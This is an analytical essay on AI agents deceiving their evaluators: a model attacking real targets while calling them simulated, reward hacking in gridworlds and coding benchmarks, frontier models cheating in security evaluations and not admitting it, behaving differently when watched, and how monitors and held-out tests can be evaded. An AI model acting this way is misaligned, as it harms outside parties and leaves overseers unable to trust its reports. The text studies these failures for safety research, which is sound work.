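In a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and say they can't separate the two explanations.

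### Was it reasonable to trust the prompt?

Anthropic's July explanation still deserves fair consideration, because Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet access, and practice networks often include realistic details. A model that strongly believed at the start that it was in a simulation could reasonably have kept believing it for a while.

Suppose a model starts out 95% confident that it is in a simulation, which means odds of 19 to 1. It then finds a clue that is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds are now 19 to 3, and the probability that the internet is real rises from 5% to 14%. A second clue of the same strength raises it to 32%, and a third to 59%. After five independent clues, it is

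3<sup>5</sup> / (3<sup>5</sup> + 19) = 243 / 262,

or about 93%. A model that was 99.9% confident at the start would reach only 20% after five clues, but 87% after eight. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and its copies judged most of the outputs to be real, so even a very strong initial belief should have given way if the clues were independent.

The clues were not fully independent. If the builders of an exercise have copied the internet faithfully, every website will look right, and the model learns almost nothing from the fifth realistic website that it did not learn from the first. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the real internet always produces such a clue, that a faithful copy does too, and that cruder simulations produce clues independently. Each clue by itself is still three times as likely if the internet is real than if it is simulated.

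| Share of simulations that copy the internet faithfully | Probability of a real internet after five clues | After any number of further clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | Approaches 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | At most 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | At most 34% |
| 1 in 3 | 14% | 14% |

A model that considers faithful copies common can therefore keep believing it is in a simulation whatever it sees. The internal research model did something close to this when it decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Nobody is known to have built such a replica, which would need working copies of countless services and of the strangers who use them. A copy of one software repository is far more plausible, and would explain several clues from that repository but not clues from unrelated websites.

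In every row of the table, the clues make a real internet more likely than the initial 5%. Dependence between the clues can justify a smaller increase, but not a decrease. Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of reality as evidence of a simulation, and it became less willing to acknowledge real effects as those signs accumulated. A strong prior can't explain this. An unbiased reasoner also can't expect evidence to move it toward the convenient answer, as Everitt and Hutter showed in their work on learning from reward.

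Even a reasonable belief that the target was simulated would not have justified the attack. Suppose that making progress in the exercise gains 1 point if the target is simulated, and that attacking a real target loses 100. With a 5% chance that the target is real, attacking yields 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 points on average. It is worthwhile only when that chance is below about 1%. Mythos 5 put the chance at 5% and carried on, so its decision to attack was a problem as well as its reading of the evidence.

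### Did the stated beliefs drive the actions?

A biased belief may allow an agent to do something it otherwise wouldn't, or it may only be an excuse for something the agent would have done anyway. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. In every run where it did, it had described either its whole environment or the people in it as fake, which is consistent with both possibilities.

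The edited transcripts are more informative, and the results differ by model. The internal research model acted on whatever it asserted in its reasoning about whether the situation was real, so its stated belief probably affected what it did. Mythos 5 acted almost the same way even after large changes to what it wrote about this. It might have needed only some room for doubt to proceed, which would explain why the unambiguous statement stopped it. In one run it wrote that it was seeing either the real repository or "a very complete simulation", and it proceeded anyway.

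Another possible explanation for the effect of that statement is that Mythos 5 responded to a recent and forceful line of text, whether it concerned reality or permission. The statement appeared in the last output before the model's next action. The reminder about scope was also most effective there, although it gave no information about whether anything was real. AISI's results fit this explanation too, since 16 facts about the maintainer stopped none of the attacks, while an added prohibition stopped 22 of 25.

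Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. A biased judgment about whether the situation was real can't have caused an attack if the model never considered that question.

The momentum effect could also have a cause that involves no preference. Ortega and colleagues showed that a sequence model can treat its own past choices as evidence that they were right, as though an expert had made them. Similarly, a model could infer from a transcript full of its actions against a target that the target belongs to the exercise. This would bias its reasoning toward continuing, whether or not continuing helped it finish the task.

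An experiment like Howe and Carroll's could help separate these explanations. In the incidents and the tests based on them, "simulated" was always the convenient answer. Researchers could instead build an exercise that the model can complete only if its surroundings are real, and show it the same mixed evidence. If it then leaned toward "real", the task would be driving its interpretation. If it still leaned toward "simulated", a habit from training or the momentum of its earlier actions would be the better explanation.

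## How can an agent be tested against its true objective?

A test of an agent's true performance needs a measurement that the agent neither receives nor controls, because its reward, its model's predictions and its own account of its situation can all look good while it does badly. The cleaning robot with tape over its lens cleans nothing but gets the full score its world model predicted, so checking predictions against rewards reveals no fault. Asking the agent isn't enough either, since Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated while it attacked real ones.

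### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small test environments. Each is a grid of at most 10 × 10 squares on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent receives a reward from a function R. A performance function, R\*, scores what the designers actually want, and the agent never sees its output. The two functions differ in five of the environments. In the other four they are identical, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a lava lake that moves after training.

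One of those five is a tomato garden. The agent waters a plant by walking over it, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent, while the performance function counts the plants that really are watered. If the agent steps on a certain square, it puts a bucket over its head, and every plant then looks watered to it. The bucket is a delusion box with a single setting, and Leike and colleagues, who include Orseau, connect it to Ring and Orseau's paper.

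Suppose every plant starts out watered and an honest agent passes each one every 20 steps. A plant watered k steps ago is still wet with probability 0.97<sup>k</sup>, so the average share of wet plants is

(1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>) / (20 × 0.03) ≈ 0.76.

If the agent instead spends a whole 100-step episode under the bucket, the same formula with 100 in place of 20 gives 0.32.

| | Plants that look watered (reward) | Plants that are watered (performance) |
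|---|---|---|
| Agent walks its rounds | 76% | 76% |
| Agent stays under the bucket | 100% | 32% |

By the last step under the bucket, only about 5% of the plants are still wet.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both earned high rewards by using the bucket and did poorly on the performance function, R\*. They also failed in a boat race that gives 3 points for each arrow the boat crosses in the right direction. They went back and forth over the same arrow instead of completing laps. The agents needed a good deal of tuning to maximise even the visible reward, but no tuning would have taught them about R\*, because nothing they received depended on it.

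A performance function tests the agent and its reward together, and the tomatoes die whichever of the two is at fault. Failing the test therefore doesn't mean that the agent is to blame, which answers the complaint that the test is unfair to an agent that can't know the bucket doesn't water the tomatoes. Leike and colleagues accept that the agent may have no way to tell, and say they want agents that follow an objective in spirit and not to the letter.

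A learned reward can also fail in the same garden. In an experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, an agent learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of runs. After 1,800 comparisons it had learned that entering a square with a tomato is good, so it stayed at a single plant. Its true performance fell after some batches of comparisons and recovered after others. The researchers could see this only because they had the true reward to measure it with.

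### Language models in the same grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these environments to language models. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but not the goal, partly because the models might have read about the environments in training. These are the average scores in the tomato garden:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
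|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, so choosing a model by its visible reward would have selected the one with the lowest hidden score. The bottom model's two scores are identical, as they would be if it never used the bucket. The other three models' hidden scores are too close together for their order to mean much, and all four models did badly compared with the best possible hidden score of about 15.

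A good hidden score can also be misleading. In another environment, one square on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of shutting the agent down, and a button off to the side disables the shutdown. The designers want an agent that ignores the button. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score of the four models, but it had mistaken the shutdown square for an object to collect. It walked in, was stopped, and concluded that it had picked up the object. The performance function scores only behaviour, not the reasons for it, so it can't show whether a model would behave as well in a different layout.

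Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller open models on the visible reward. This widened the gap between the two scores, because the models settled on the rewarded behavior that was easiest to find before they found anything better.

### Tests that the programmer holds back

Outside a toy world, nobody can write down R\*. If designers had a complete rule for what they want, they could have used it as the reward. Instead, they test the agent against a substitute. For software, the usual substitute is a held-out test, which the agent can't see while it works.

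Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared visible and held-out tests on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. For a database, one might join two tables and another might group some rows. The held-out tests combine features, as a real user would, but ask for nothing that the written specification doesn't already require. The measure is simply

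Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

All the coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how it searched for solutions. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those needing more than 25,000. In one extreme case, an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

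Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap Δ as a sign that the agent gamed the tests, but a programmer who honestly tries and fails to make the features work together will produce the same gap. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as we would expect if the cause were lack of skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) says that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Someone who needs a working database can rely on Δ as a warning whatever the cause, but a developer who wants to fix the agent has to find out whether it gamed the tests or lacked the skill to do the task.

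Held-out tests can also give wrong results. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with human review on 145 clearly stated programming problems. A few legitimate solutions failed a single held-out test, usually because of an edge case or slow code. Three solutions from Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test without solving the problem in general. They used shortcuts that the tests happened not to expose, such as computing small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones.

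GPT-5, a language model that read the code, did better. It raised one false alarm on these problems and missed none of the confirmed cases. However, the reviewers mostly looked at solutions that some detector had already flagged, so the confirmed cases would probably leave out any trick that every detector missed.

### Other sensors, real trials and later checks

The inspector's white cloth is a useful second check because taping over the camera lens doesn't affect it. If a plan has a 10% chance of falsifying the camera's reading and, independently, a 10% chance of falsifying the cloth's, it has only a 1% chance of falsifying both. But if both readings pass through one computer that the robot can alter, a single act can falsify them together, and the second sensor adds almost nothing. Decoupled feedback also depends on some reports coming from places the corruption hasn't reached.

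The British incident in July 2026 was discovered through a sensor of this kind, security monitoring that had no part in scoring the exercise. According to AISI, the monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted to a real project.

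If an agent plans or trains inside a learned model, its designers also need to test it in the real environment, using a measurement independent of its reward. The Doom controllers that scored highest in the learned game did badly in the real one. A real trial isn't enough if the designers look only at the reward, because the tape earns reward in the real office too. Even a perfect inspection doesn't help if it takes place in a simulated office that lacks the partition.

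Some facts become measurable only later. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. In the office, somebody may eventually move the filing cabinet and find a year's dirt under it. Such checks are hard for an agent to prepare for, but they come too late to prevent the harm they reveal.

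### How often models cheat in tests

Evaluators have the same problem as designers, because a model can score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) studies this problem in the institute's cybersecurity exercises. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that achieves a goal through an unintended shortcut, with or without intent to deceive. A language model read the full record of each run and marked the cheating attempts. It can miss some, so the results are lower bounds.

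All five models attempted to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the study's charts:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the difference between the top and bottom rows. AISI found no clear relationship with capability and suspects that training methods matter more.

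The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the scoring software for answers. One exercise was impossible because of a configuration mistake, but the model kept trying. It eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure.

When AISI also asked the models what they had done, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would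 be cheating and then took it.

AISI manually reviews the records for its published capability results and says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated without getting caught. This can't rule out undetected cheating, which is the kind that matters most.

Cheating can make a capability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated:

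| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so scoring the run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption. Leaving such runs out avoids this, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider the figures from any of these three methods robust. In some runs, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, so those tests were no longer effectively held out.

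### An agent that recognises the test

Hiding the score is of limited use if the agent can tell when it is being scored. Leike and colleagues also built an environment to test this, in which a shortcut crosses a penalty square. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and crossing the square reduces its reward by 30 points only when one is. The performance function always subtracts the 30 points. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The researchers compare this to diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

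Language models often write that they suspect they are being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo Research examined early versions of the model. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but didn't think this was much evidence for or against the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of the behaviour behind the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

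### When every measurement could be false

If an agent can falsify anything its designers might measure, including the inspector's cloth, the only source of information left is the model it used to plan the deception. A robot that tapes over a lens because it predicts what the covered lens will show probably represents, somewhere in its world model, that the lens is covered.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a learned world model to report what it knows. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model then "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that it uses this fact to predict the picture, but the picture doesn't show the tampering.

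The obvious approach, training the model to answer questions whose answers people already know, would reward two different ways of answering equally. A direct translator reports the relevant fact from the model, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

Suppose an inspector correctly labels the floor clean or dirty after each of 1,000 ordinary shifts. The translator and the simulator both match all 1,000 labels. Their answers differ only when the robot finds a trick that makes the inspector think a dirty floor is clean. The translator then answers "dirty" and the simulator answers "clean". If the inspector had already been fooled in 20 of the training shifts, the simulator would still match all 1,000 labels but the translator would match only 980, so training would favour the simulator.

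Friedl and colleagues turned this into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world:

Pr<sub>M<sup>A</sup></sub>(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr<sub>M<sup>A</sup></sub>(Y = ŷ | o) for every alternative ŷ.

Here Y is the fact in question, y is the agent's answer, o is what the agent observes, and M<sup>A</sup> is its model. An honest agent that knows enough is truthful, but rewarding correct answers may not train an agent to be honest, because the reward can depend only on what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

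The second result applies to training methods that don't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. It shows that such a method may pick the wrong agent, but not how likely this is. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agents to tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its designers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the problem of translating between models.

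*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to keep a secret, such as a word they must not say. Several techniques made auditors more successful at uncovering the secrets. Some used only the models' answers, and others used their internal activations. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could check the auditors' answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how well each of its answers is overseen, from poorly to well, and then asking it, once deployed, to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern correctly, and no ideal evaluator is available to confirm that it has.

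### Programs that hide a missing diamond

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, made a version of the problem that researchers can score. In one of their four datasets, each example is a short program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" then change things. Finally, the program measures how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

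In one example, the robber takes the diamond from the vault but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has replaced the functions that report shine and contents. The measurements of hardness, shine and contents all pass even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where all three measurements pass and the diamond is still there.

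A detector gets 5,000 simple examples with nothing falsified and 20,000 harder ones, of which 10% are fake positives. It has to distinguish real positives from fake ones without ever learning the true answers for the harder programs. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

One of the more successful methods uses examples of incomplete tampering. If the hardness test passes but the shine test fails, somebody has probably falsified only the hardness measurement. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to recognise such cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement passes. This could work on a robot that sometimes tapes over its camera but forgets the cloth, but not on one that never makes that mistake, because the probe would have no examples to train on.

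On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers. Another dataset has stories about an AI that must either make a profit or fool its auditor. On these stories, the botched-tampering probe did best but was far from perfect, while a detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. On the most realistic dataset, where the task is to tell whether a function that passes its tests is correct, no method closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated all the tampering themselves, so the results don't show how well these methods would do against an agent that had learned to tamper.

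### What happens when designers train on the hidden test

Leike and colleagues say that agents trained with access to the hidden performance function "would not constitute progress". In the tomato garden, such an agent would learn to avoid that particular bucket, but its score would not indicate what it would do with a different one.

Suppose designers build 100 cleaning robots, and 50 of them cheat. A hidden test detects 45 of the cheats and passes the other 55 robots, 5 of which cheat. The designers retrain the 45 until they pass too. If 30 of them learn to clean and 15 learn to cheat in a way the test misses, all 100 robots now pass and 20 of them cheat. Fewer robots cheat than before, but the test, which used to detect nine cheats in ten, now detects none, and four times as many cheats pass it. Uesato and colleagues' penalty for detected tampering had a similar effect.

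METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because that training might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR says it could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to evade the monitoring. Determining whether a model had improved or had learned to evade monitoring would require access to the developer's internal systems, which a test just before release doesn't provide.

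A test also becomes less reliable when designers use it only to choose between versions of the robot. The winner's score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the robot overestimates the plan it picks. The winner may have been lucky, but choosing by score can also favour versions that cheat. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Codex had its largest gap under a search strategy that always kept the program with the best visible score. Designers can limit the damage by writing new tests and by keeping one that has no influence on training or on the choice between versions. If the robot fails that last test and they fix it in response, they will need another test.
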